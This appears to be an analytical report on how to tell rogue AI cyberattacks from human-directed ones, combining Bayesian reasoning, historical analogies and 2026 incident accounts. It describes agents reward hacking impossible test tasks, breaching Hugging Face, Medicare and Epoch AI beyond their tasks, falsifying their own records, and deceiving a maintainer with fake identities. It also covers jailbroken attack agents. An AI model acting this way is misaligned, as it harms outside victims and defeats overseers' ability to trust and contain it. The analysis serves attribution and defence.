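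The probability is still about 1%. The inhuman speed already shows that an AI agent did the work. Given that, the long hours and the style of the comments are equally likely whether or not anyone ordered the attack, so each has a ratio of 1. The three clues together have a ratio of 10, the same as any one of them alone. The long hours and the comments would matter if the analyst were wrong about the speed, but they don't give her any more evidence about who wanted the grid to fail.

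Reports can share a source in the same way. If three security companies each conclude that the agent acted alone, and all three worked from the same copied log, a forged log would mislead all of them. If the chance of such a forgery is 1% when no rogue AI was responsible, the three reports together can raise the probability of a rogue AI to at most 9%. Treating them as independent would give a likelihood ratio of a million and a probability of 99.9%.

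Jaynes admits to a similar simplification in his own calculation, which treats each of Stewart's 37,100 guesses as independent. But after a few hundred guesses with the same unexplained excess of correct ones, common sense would lead us to suspect some systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. A single hidden mirror could account for all the later successes. Jaynes says that allowing for this would change his numbers but not his general conclusions.

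For each new clue, the analyst can ask whether she would have expected it anyway if somebody had ordered the attack and the earlier clues were real. If so, the clue adds almost nothing to the case for a rogue AI.

### Which traces might separate a rogue AI from a directed one?

Once the analyst has proof that an AI agent was responsible, her odds that it was rogue rather than directed are 1 to 100. She needs evidence 100 times as probable from a rogue AI as from a directed one to reach even odds, and 1,900 times as probable to reach 95%. Bollinger and colleagues looked for such evidence in their June 2026 study for Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. The study draws on 14 expert interviews, but its chapter on behaviour relies on only three, those with the cybersecurity professional, a researcher who models security threats and an AI safety researcher.

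They asked the three experts about timing, decisions and output. In theory, a person who directs an AI agent step by step pauses to read the results and type the next command, while an agent working alone doesn't. None of the experts thought this test was reliable. Attackers have long randomised the timing of their software to avoid detection, and a rogue AI could limit its activity to office hours. The safety researcher added that an agent with no deadline might divide its work into ordinary steps whose timing looked human even if it wasn't trying to disguise itself. The test would also fail whenever a human gave the order and then left the agent to work alone.

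The experts saw almost no difference in single decisions, such as how an agent responds when a firewall blocks it, but they had more hope of finding one across a whole attack. Human attackers often buy stolen passwords or rent infrastructure from other criminals, while a rogue AI might do everything itself and leave no trail in those markets. It might also make choices that serve no sensible human purpose. The safety researcher described an AI system that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project. Another case from the interviews involved an agent that tried to damage a reviewer's reputation after the reviewer rejected its code.

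All three considered output the most reliable guide, and Bollinger and colleagues emphasise two signs. The first is excessive thoroughness. The cybersecurity professional said that human attackers do the minimum needed to achieve their goal, so they might disguise one function in a program, whereas an autonomous AI might disguise the entire program. The second is a mismatch between skill and aim, such as an operation of a quality normally seen only from states but with a trivial aim.

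Over-thoroughness seems less useful for the analyst's purpose than the experts suggest. People limit their effort because they get tired and have other things to do, but an AI agent doesn't get tired, even when it works for a criminal. It may disguise a whole program unasked whether a thief gave it the task or nobody did. Over-thoroughness may therefore distinguish AI work from human work better than it distinguishes a rogue AI from one that a criminal directs.

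A mismatch between an attack's skill and its aim is more promising evidence, since somebody who orders an attack usually wants something from it. But AI makes sophisticated attacks easier, so people with petty aims can now mount them. For example, the person behind exploit_agent, the system Google reported in November, seemed interested in media and education websites.

The grid intruder's search for a worthless file is a mismatch of this kind. The analyst judged earlier that a rogue AI would make such a search half the time and that the rival state would do so 1 time in 1,000. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 also holds for directed AI agents, the likelihood ratio between the two AI explanations is 500, and the probability of rogue AI rises from 1% to 83%. But she arrived at that figure with human hackers in mind. An agent working for a state might misunderstand its orders, or follow up every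 file name that matched a search term. If directed agents wander off like this 1 time in 50, the ratio is 25:

1/100 × 25 = 1/4, or a probability of 20%

Researchers could measure how often directed agents do this by giving agents ordinary attack tasks on isolated networks and counting how many pursue something irrelevant to the task. Bollinger and colleagues propose similar exercises, running autonomous agents in a controlled environment to see which signs work. Until someone does this, the difference between 20% and 83% depends on a guess about how directed agents behave.

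There is no confirmed case to test these signs on, so the safety researcher said he wasn't fully equipped to judge the question from evidence. Other interviewees doubted the whole approach. A security engineer said of years of trying to detect abnormal behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that", and a software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and human users. The threat researcher warned that a rogue AI might have a goal so strange that nobody would look for signs of it. A capable system could also behave like an ordinary user.

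These difficulties make it worth looking for more direct evidence, especially the agent's instructions. In the Hugging Face case, investigators found the source by connecting the victim's findings with OpenAI's; the style of the attack was not enough to identify it. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this connection deliberately when an agent uses a model hosted by an AI company. An authorised investigator places a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, where the agent will read it. The company then searches its logs from that short period for the code, and a match identifies the customer's account and session.

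Such a code works like Price's lottery number. Six random letters and digits have about 2 billion combinations, so a chance match is extremely unlikely, even though the log entry looks ordinary. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection in tests where the operator didn't try to evade the method. They also developed a second version for operators who filter or rewrite what their agents read. It hides the signal in the meaning of the text, so removing the signal also removes information the agent needs.

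The match shows only which session the agent belonged to. To learn whether anyone ordered the attack, the analyst would have to read the instructions in that session. Those could be deceptive too, because an operator might keep the real orders out of the session or word them to look innocent. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the company searches its logs honestly, but a company whose own test had gone wrong would have a reason not to. The method works only on an agent that is still active and reading what investigators leave for it, so it wouldn't help with an intruder that had already left the grid.

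## How have investigators fared with unknown culprits before?

The grid analyst's problem has real precedents. In February 1998, the Pentagon had to decide whether Iraq was breaking into its computers. Thirty years earlier, radio astronomers at Cambridge had to identify the source of a steady pulse from the sky. Astrobiologists, who hope to recognise life on other planets, have a harder task because nobody has ever confirmed a case of it.

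These episodes are well known because the answer surprised people or still hasn't been found, so they can't show how often investigators hold on to a familiar explanation for too long or give it up too easily. Measuring that would require a complete set of cases, including the unremarkable ones in which the first suspect was guilty. But the records do show what people knew at each point and what changed their minds.

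### Hackers or Iraq?

On 3 February 1998, the US Air Force's computer emergency team told the FBI that somebody was breaking into military computers. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise. The intruders used a flaw in the Solaris operating system that people had been exploiting for about a year. Vatis (1999), then head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told a Senate subcommittee in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999* that they got into more than 500 military, government and private systems.

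The United States was then close to war with Iraq, which had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites. About 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were on their way to the Persian Gulf. Investigators traced some of the traffic to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Vatis testified that the timing and the route led many officials to believe that Iraq was responsible.

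Others, including John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, doubted it. While the culprits were still unidentified, Hamre told reporters he did not believe the attacks were connected to Iraq (The Independent, *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer*). He also said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but that the overseas link left them unsure (Kozaryn 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*).

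The timing was weaker evidence than it seemed. Congressional researchers estimated that people tried to break into Pentagon computers 250,000 times a year (Los Angeles Times, 1998). At that rate, about 18,000 attempts would have occurred during the 26 days of the intrusions, so any military crisis would have coincided with thousands of them. These break-ins were unusually frequent and systematic, which made coincidence less likely but did not rule it out. The link to Emirnet was also ambiguous, because hackers often hide by routing traffic through several countries.

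Still, two modest clues can together shift the odds considerably. With invented likelihood ratios of 5 for the timing and 4 for Emirnet, both favouring Iraq, an official who began at 20 to 1 in favour of hackers would reach even odds. That would be enough to justify investigating Iraq urgently, but nowhere near enough to justify bombing it.

The investigation soon centred on two young people in California and one in Israel. A court allowed the FBI to intercept their data, and the intercepts helped investigators obtain search warrants, according to the FBI's *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* (1998). On 25 February agents searched the homes of the two Californians, both 16. They confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about the Israeli, an older teenager who had been guiding them. The confessions came 22 days after the Air Force's report, and an arrest followed in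 Israel by 18 March.

Solar Sunrise is the sort of case that would appear in the grid analyst's file of 20 intrusions during standoffs. If investigators had closed it in the first week and blamed Iraq, the file would have listed it as the work of a state. One such mistake could raise her base rate for the rival state from 55% to 60%, which would make the same mistake more likely in the next crisis.

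### A signal nobody could explain

In August 1967, Jocelyn Bell, a research student at Cambridge, noticed what she called a bit of "scruff" on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. It always came from the same patch of sky and kept sidereal time, which follows the stars instead of the Sun. On about 28 November, a faster recording showed the scruff was a series of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, first assumed the pulses were man-made.

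That was a sensible guess, since radio telescopes pick up a lot of interference. *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979) describes how the group then worked through the ordinary explanations. They ruled out radar reflected off the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building near the telescope. Hewish asked other observatories whether they were causing the signal, since astronomers also work to sidereal time. Two colleagues picked up the pulses with a different telescope and receiver, which ruled out an equipment fault.

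Hewish reanalysed the records and found that the source's position was constant, as he explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pulsars and High Density Physics* (1974). Earlier in the autumn, changes in the signal's strength had made the source appear to move, which wrongly suggested that it wasn't in the sky at all.

The remaining facts were stranger. The pulses kept time to better than one part in a million, and at any one frequency each lasted about 16 milliseconds. A source can't switch on and off as a whole faster than light can cross it, and light travels about 5,000 km in 16 milliseconds, so this source had to be smaller than most planets. The signal also occupied a narrow band that swept down in frequency, much like the signals of some military radars.

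No known natural object behaved like this, so Hewish considered whether the signal came from another civilisation. He reasoned that the senders would probably live on a planet. As it orbited its star, the pulses would arrive slightly closer together while it moved towards Earth and slightly further apart while it moved away. Hewish timed the pulses daily for about three and a half weeks from 11 December and found only the effect of Earth's own orbit.

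On 21 December, Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it very unlikely that two lots of "little green men" would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal to Earth. But if the pulses came from an unknown kind of star, a telescope that had found one would be likely to find more. Two more sources turned up in January.

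Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, points out that this evidence did not fully exclude aliens. A transmitter placed far from any star would show no orbit, and there could be several sources if civilisations were common. But each added assumption lowers the prior of the alien story, as the decoy did for the rival state. Penny thinks the group was reasonable to reject an artificial origin.

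Meanwhile, another Cambridge astronomer, Peter Scheuer, found that the thin gas between the stars could produce two of the features that had looked artificial. The gas delays lower frequencies more than higher ones, which turns a short burst of many frequencies into a downward sweep. It can also make a source fade and reappear. These features were therefore much more probable under a natural explanation than the astronomers had first thought.

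In mid-January, Hewish proposed that the source might be a vibrating neutron star, the extremely dense core left when a large star explodes. The physicists Baade and Zwicky had predicted such objects in 1934, but nobody had knowingly observed one. The explanation therefore came from the Cambridge group's catch-all, although theorists elsewhere had already thought of it.

This proposal came about seven weeks after the first clear pulses, and it was partly wrong. Thomas Gold soon suggested that the stars were spinning and predicted that their pulses would gradually slow down. Observations of a pulsar in the Crab Nebula confirmed the prediction. By 1974, astronomers had found more than 130 pulsars, some spinning so fast that any other kind of star would have broken apart.

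The participants disagree about how seriously they took the alien explanation. Bell Burnell told Penny that the idea was "always tongue in cheek, or a joke". Penny cites a letter of 9 February 1968 from Martin Ryle, the head of the group. Ryle still listed intelligent beings as one of two plausible explanations, but then said that this one could perhaps be discounted.

### Life on other planets

Astronomers who search for life on distant planets look for biosignatures, which are signs such as a gas that living things produce. Catling and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to estimate the probability of life from such a sign, and *Life Beyond the Solar System* (2018) recommends this sort of approach to help scientists from different fields work together. If D is the data from the telescope and C is the context, such as the planet's temperature and the type of star it orbits, then:

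P(life | D, C) = P(D | C, life) × P(life | C) / [P(D | C, life) × P(life | C) + P(D | C, no life) × P(no life | C)]

This applies Bayes' theorem to two explanations. The context matters because the same gas can be strong evidence of life on one planet and weak evidence on another, where ordinary chemistry would produce it anyway.

The prior, P(life | C), is a problem because Earth is the only planet known to have life. *Toward Inferring the Surface Fluxes of Biosignature Gases on Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) analyzed a simulated observation of the planet TRAPPIST-1 e and found a 76% probability that gases were leaving the surface at rates consistent with life. This is the probability of a biosignature, though readers could easily mistake it for the probability of life. The paper explains that converting one into the other requires a prior that nobody knows.

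The framework also depends on P(D | C, no life), the chance of seeing the same data on a lifeless planet. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) notes that astronomers have to constrain this number tightly before they can estimate the probability of life. Vickers and colleagues objected in 2023 that the number is unknown because it depends partly on non-biological causes that nobody has thought of. "No life" is a catch-all hypothesis that covers every chemical and geological process that could mimic life, known or not, so it has the same defect that Barnard pointed out to Savage.

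Past claims of life on Mars show how hard it is to attribute evidence to an unknown culprit. One of the best known rests on an experiment aboard NASA's Viking landers in 1976, and its supporters were still defending it in 2016. After Viking, scientists claimed to have found traces of past life in the Martian meteorite ALH84001, but researchers now think non-biological processes are the more likely cause, according to the *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022).

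Choosing better signs can reduce the problem. *Life on the Edge* (2025) argues that, to avoid false positives, researchers should prefer specific biosignatures, which rarely occur without life, to sensitive ones, which most inhabited planets would show. This should help with known false positives. But researchers can only check a biosignature against the non-biological processes they know about, so it doesn't fully answer Vickers and colleagues.

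Looking at more planets helps less than one might expect. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) examines surveys in which astronomers admit that they don't know how often "confounders", non-biological causes of a positive result, occur. Imagine a survey that never misses life. If a fraction f of planets has life, and each lifeless planet has a chance c of a false positive, then the share of planets that test positive is:

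f + (1 − f) × c

Suppose astronomers know that c is 10%, and all 100 planets in the survey test positive. If none had life, the chance of all 100 testing positive would be 0.1¹⁰⁰, so the case for life would be overwhelming.

Now suppose they know nothing about c and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If life exists, they treat f the same way. The 100 positive results could mean that life is common, but they could also mean that some unknown chemical process is common. Averaging over the possible values gives a likelihood ratio for life of only:

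1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 5.2

The ratio would reach 10 only if more than 12,000 planets tested positive without a single negative. The paper likewise concludes that the evidence can overwhelmingly favor life over the rival explanation only with an extraordinarily large number of detections. Fixing c at a convenient value wouldn't solve the problem, since it would just hide the uncertainty.

The same problem would affect an analyst who has ten unexplained intrusions, each with a trace that suggests a rogue AI. Together the traces would be extremely strong evidence if she knew that such a trace appears in 1% of other intrusions. Without knowing that rate, she can't rule out that an undiscovered cause of false traces accounts for all ten.

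### What kind of evidence decided?

In December 1967, neither aliens nor neutron stars had a confirmed case, so the astronomers couldn't use a count of past cases to choose between them. Neutron stars had better support from physics, which implied that they could form and that they would be small and dense enough to produce such fast pulses. The case for aliens rested almost entirely on how regular the signal was. Investigators therefore have reason to examine the arguments for a new kind of culprit, such as arguments based on laboratory tests of what AI systems can do, instead of treating all culprits with no confirmed cases alike.

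Base rates were a better guide at the Pentagon than at Cambridge. Hackers constantly tried to break into military computers, and they turned out to be responsible. Interference also constantly disturbed radio telescopes, but it did not cause the pulses. Hewish lost little by starting with the wrong explanation, because he began testing it the next day. The Pentagon could have done enormous harm if it had acted on its suspicion of Iraq before testing it.

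Investigators made progress in both cases by looking for evidence that would differ between the rival explanations. More of the same evidence would not have helped, because another hundred intrusions during the crisis would have fitted either Iraq or hackers, and another thousand pulses from the first source would have been just as regular whether they came from a star or a transmitter. The wiretap, however, could connect the intrusions to particular people, and the timing measurements could reveal a planet's orbit. For the grid analyst, the nearest equivalent is to trace the agent to its session and read its instructions.

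Finding a second source at Cambridge counted against an alien origin because separate civilisations were unlikely to send such similar signals. A second example would help much less in telling life from unknown chemistry, since both could occur on many planets. More grid intrusions of the same kind would suggest a common cause, but wouldn't show whether that cause was a rogue AI or a criminal who kept using the same agent.

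Even good investigators may need more time than a government thinks it has. According to Hamre, officials in the Solar Sunrise case were leaning towards the right answer after about a week, but getting the confessions took roughly two more weeks. During a standoff, a government might have to decide what to do in that interval, when the rival state seemed less likely to be behind the attack but nobody could yet say who was.

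## What did the first confirmed cases in 2026 show?

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had about as much evidence as investigators could hope to find inside a breached network. Within days they knew that AI agents had carried out the break-in. They did not know that nobody had ordered it, and they probably could not have learned this from their own records.

### From break-in to attribution

The agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole campaign, in many thousands of separate actions. Staff used their own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused to process real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2,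 a freely downloadable model they could run on their own machines.

Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been forecasting. It did not know which model had powered the agents, but considered either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. In either case, an attacker would have chosen the model as a tool. Hugging Face's published account did not include the possibility that an AI developer's own model had carried out the intrusion during a test.

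It is hard to blame the company for this, because the only AI attacks already on record were directed by humans, and proof that an AI was involved doesn't show whether it was rogue or following human direction. The agents seemed to be running on software made for security research, which was consistent with a test but also with a criminal attack. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts have seen several groups use open-source security-testing agents in real intrusions.

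OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal research systems, but nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff searched files from an account that their agents had been using on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials.

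OpenAI's August technical report describes where the two investigations overlapped. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's.

The server name was probably the strongest link, because it is hard to see how it could appear in an unrelated break-in. The credentials and the outside account are not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account. Together, the links left little doubt that the attack had come through OpenAI's systems.

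The traces did not rule out that someone had ordered the agents' actions. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI, or an employee with a grudge, could have left the same traces. To exclude those explanations, investigators needed records that only OpenAI had, showing what it had asked the agents to do and how the agents had reasoned about it.

Some luck was involved too. The alert of 19 July was set off by agents gaining control of OpenAI's own systems, in an episode separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that episode, the company might have taken much longer to look.

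OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents using an internal service as an improvised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the same service. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Until 20 July, OpenAI had the culprit's records and Hugging Face had the victim's, but neither company knew the other was involved.

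### What were the agents after?

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given an impossible task started looking for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

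According to METR, hundreds of agents attacked the company mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer reached by the wrong method. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never put such a check in place, in which case the agents were trying to get around an obstacle that did not exist.

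The grid analyst's imaginary intruder had a similar mismatch between effort and aim, because it spent most of its time searching for a worthless file. Hugging Face might in principle have noticed the mismatch, though it is much easier to see once you know about the test. According to OpenAI, one agent used a stolen production credential to read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models, which seems like little gain for a thief. But the agents also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, as an ordinary thief might.

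OpenAI's account of the motive puts slightly more emphasis than METR's on the agents' guess that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Either way, no human wanted the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, METR found that some agents joined the attack while recognising that it fell outside their assigned tasks.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. All the transcripts came from OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or confirm its findings.

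But Hugging Face had found the server name and the outside account in evidence that OpenAI did not control. A cover-up would also have required OpenAI to fake many transcripts to confess to something deeply embarrassing. Together, these points are enough to count the case as confirmed.

METR also found that the agents had falsified some of their own records, which should worry anyone who hopes to settle attribution by reading them. The agents expected the scorer to check the records, so they researched how to falsify them, and managed to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. These don't cast doubt on who ordered the attack, because the agents were disguising their own actions, not OpenAI's instructions, but a more capable agent might falsify more.

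### Who found the other cases?

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, described an agent that had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that nobody had told it to deceive people. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests the same day, and one of the incidents disclosed that day was a break-in to a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin,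 2026).

*Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by 6 August Meta was investigating how one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A month later, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another OpenAI case.

The table gives the date of each event and the date by which someone had traced it to an AI system. Where only the disclosure has a firm date, the table lists the attribution as "by" that date.

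| Case | Event | Attribution | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | from April | by 30 July | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI |
| Open-source project, during a British test | by early August | by 4 August | AI Security Institute |
| Two further escapes from OpenAI's tests | by early August | by 5 August | OpenAI |
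| Another company, during a Meta test | by early August | by 6 August | Meta, still investigating |
| German wiki forum | weeks before its disclosure | by 7 September | OpenAI |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | by 21 October | Trajectory Labs, which ran the test |

Some of these rows are better supported than others. In the Epoch case, the victim and the tester each had evidence of the same events. Most of the other rows depend largely on the account of the organisation that ran the agent, and Meta's case was still under investigation when it became public.

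The Medicare intrusion happened more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not discover it until August. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When the Australian government's statistics portal denied it some information, the agent got around the restrictions and reached non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government does not believe the agent accessed anyone's medical records. Three other government bodies may also have been affected, but investigators had not confirmed this.

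OpenAI found the intrusion 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity for misbehaviour. It notified the agency that runs the portal 30 days later, by writing to a public mailbox. Agency staff read the message the next day and reported it to Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The responsible minister said the mailbox also received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Whoever opened the message therefore had to judge whether its extraordinary claim was another hoax.

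In the Epoch case, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them never to give up on finding the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Epoch received 487 messages in three hours, some signed with the names of real employees.

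Trajectory learned what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not independently verified this. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events that month, none of which exposed private data. Epoch had agreed to take part before the last one.

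Only the Hugging Face, Medicare and Epoch cases have a clear enough public record to show whether the victims recognised what had happened to them. Hugging Face and Epoch both realised that they were dealing with AI agents, while the Australian agency in the Medicare case learned of its intrusion from OpenAI's email. All three victims learned from the organisation running the agents that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

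Three cases are too few to show that victims can't work this out alone. Victims recognised none of the three, but by the formula behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with their recognising as many as 63% of such cases. The sample is also biased, because these cases became public when a developer or tester found them and admitted to them. If a developer never looked, or kept quiet, the victim may still have the intrusion on file as unsolved or as the work of criminals.

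Public counts are also likely to lag behind actual incidents. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases. The Medicare intrusion was not among them, though OpenAI had known of it for five weeks. Tom's Hardware points to a likely explanation, that OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track". An analyst will therefore hear last about the cases she most needs. An analyst who checked the record on 1 July 2026 would have found no confirmed case, although an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal two weeks earlier.

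The table is probably incomplete for the same reasons. A Romanian report from November, Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, cites a monitoring website that attributed dozens of unintended cyberattacks in 2026 to AI systems that had escaped control. That figure depends on what the website counts as an attack.

### Attacks that somebody did order

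Meanwhile, people were handing more of their own attacks over to AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking hackers, reported the first malicious programs it had seen that used a language model while running. That month, Anthropic also reported on GTG-1002, its name for the suspected Chinese state group that had used Claude Code for espionage.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was reporting that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI models to "industrial-scale" use. It had found one attacker planning a large campaign with a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI and thought it might have stopped the campaign in time.

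Google's assessment changed again between September and November. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets as of September. The most advanced case in that report was a mass theft of passwords and keys that an attacker planned, built and carried out with an AI coding tool in under six hours. In November Google reported exploit_agent, the system that turned newly published security patches into attacks. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, called it the first example her group had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence, from finding the flaw to getting in.

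The evidence for that first is good but has gaps. The exposed server held data stolen from victims as well as the attack system. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations the operator had attacked, or establish that an exploit written by the system was responsible for the stolen data. Google also did not name the operator. The idea that Russian-speaking hackers were behind it rests on Russian comments in a configuration file, which anyone could have written to mislead investigators.

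The same file is much better evidence that somebody was in charge. One comment labels a set of access keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", the kind of note people leave when setting up a project. Investigators found the file on the machine that ran the agents and, as with Hugging Face, could not have got this evidence from a victim's network.

A campaign discovered in November, which Malbear Labs called Operation Snowball, shows how easily an investigator could go wrong without such records. Anna Pham, founder of the non-profit, found a server running a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash. Somebody had removed the model's safeguards with a 78,000-character prompt and set it to attack companies. Over more than two weeks, the agent broke into a European telecommunications company and 13 affiliated firms and gained access to millions of patient records.

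The agent treated the campaign as a video game. It awarded itself up to 50 points for getting into a server and 2,000 for a security platform, and had 3,725 points when Pham found it. The operator mostly left it alone, checking on its progress and setting the next goal. Some of the operator's messages were just two words telling it to continue. According to Știrile ProTV, Pham said the agent was not rogue, because it had done exactly what its operator set it up to do.

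If a victim had recovered only a fragment of this agent's reasoning, in which it congratulated itself on its score, the fragment might have looked like strong evidence of a rogue AI. It would have resembled the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with their test. The difference was in the operator's prompts. A person can give an agent an odd motive to make it work harder, so an odd motive is weaker evidence of a rogue AI than it seems.

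Stolen accounts can also mislead investigators. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in which attackers broke into a business's cloud systems to run AI models at its expense. Others resold such access on underground markets. The method of Chocron and colleagues traces an agent to a customer's account, so in such cases it might lead investigators to another victim instead of the attacker.

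No source seems to count directed and rogue attacks in the same way, but directed attacks have almost certainly hit more organisations. In August, attackers used language models to choose and attack hundreds of users of PaperCut, a print management program. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent for security testing, against companies and public bodies in finance, health care, energy and other sectors.

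### A new kind of actor, or a failure of containment?

Commentators disagree about what the rogue cases are. Some see them as containment failures, in which identifiable companies ran dangerous tests badly. The Hugging Face case strongly supports this reading. OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off, included impossible ones by mistake, and let the evaluation continue after an early alert. It called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. In the Epoch case, Trajectory deliberately set an impossible task, told the agents never to give up, and later admitted failings in its procedures.

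The Australian government has also focused on the owner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. An official who thinks this way will say that OpenAI breached the Medicare portal, much as we say that a chemical company polluted a river.

Others see a new kind of actor. In the same technical report, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the first known case of an automated "agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. It argued that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and pursued an aim that no person had given them.

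The Medicare case is harder to explain as a hacking test that got out of hand, because that agent's task was to look up public spending. The British agent's fake identities are also hard to explain on the containment view, because a tester who forgets to block a connection lets an agent reach people outside the test but doesn't tell it to deceive them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* combines the two views. It explains the Hugging Face attack as reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a method the designer did not intend, and also calls poorly contained agents an "emerging threat source" that security teams should plan for. Combining the views seems right, because the people responsible for an agent may be liable for harm that nobody ordered, and we can still ask which kinds of agents are more likely to cause harm.

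The two views address separate questions for the grid analyst. Suppose a laboratory in the rival state was testing an agent that escaped and shut down part of the grid. It would be true that "the intrusion came from the rival state", and that state might owe compensation for its laboratory's carelessness. But its government would not have launched an attack, and a retaliatory strike would be a terrible mistake. The analyst therefore needs to report both who owned the agent and whether anyone intended the result.

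The containment view does affect how often she should expect such cases. If they arise mainly from tests with weak barriers, better barriers should make them rarer. If the models behave the same way in ordinary work, as the Medicare agent did when it was only looking up statistics, cases should become more common as people use agents more widely.

According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the developer's remedies address the cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI has partly answered these questions for the Hugging Face incident by disclosing that some of the agents came from a model it had trained during a period when agents could already use an unintended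 message board and reach the internet.

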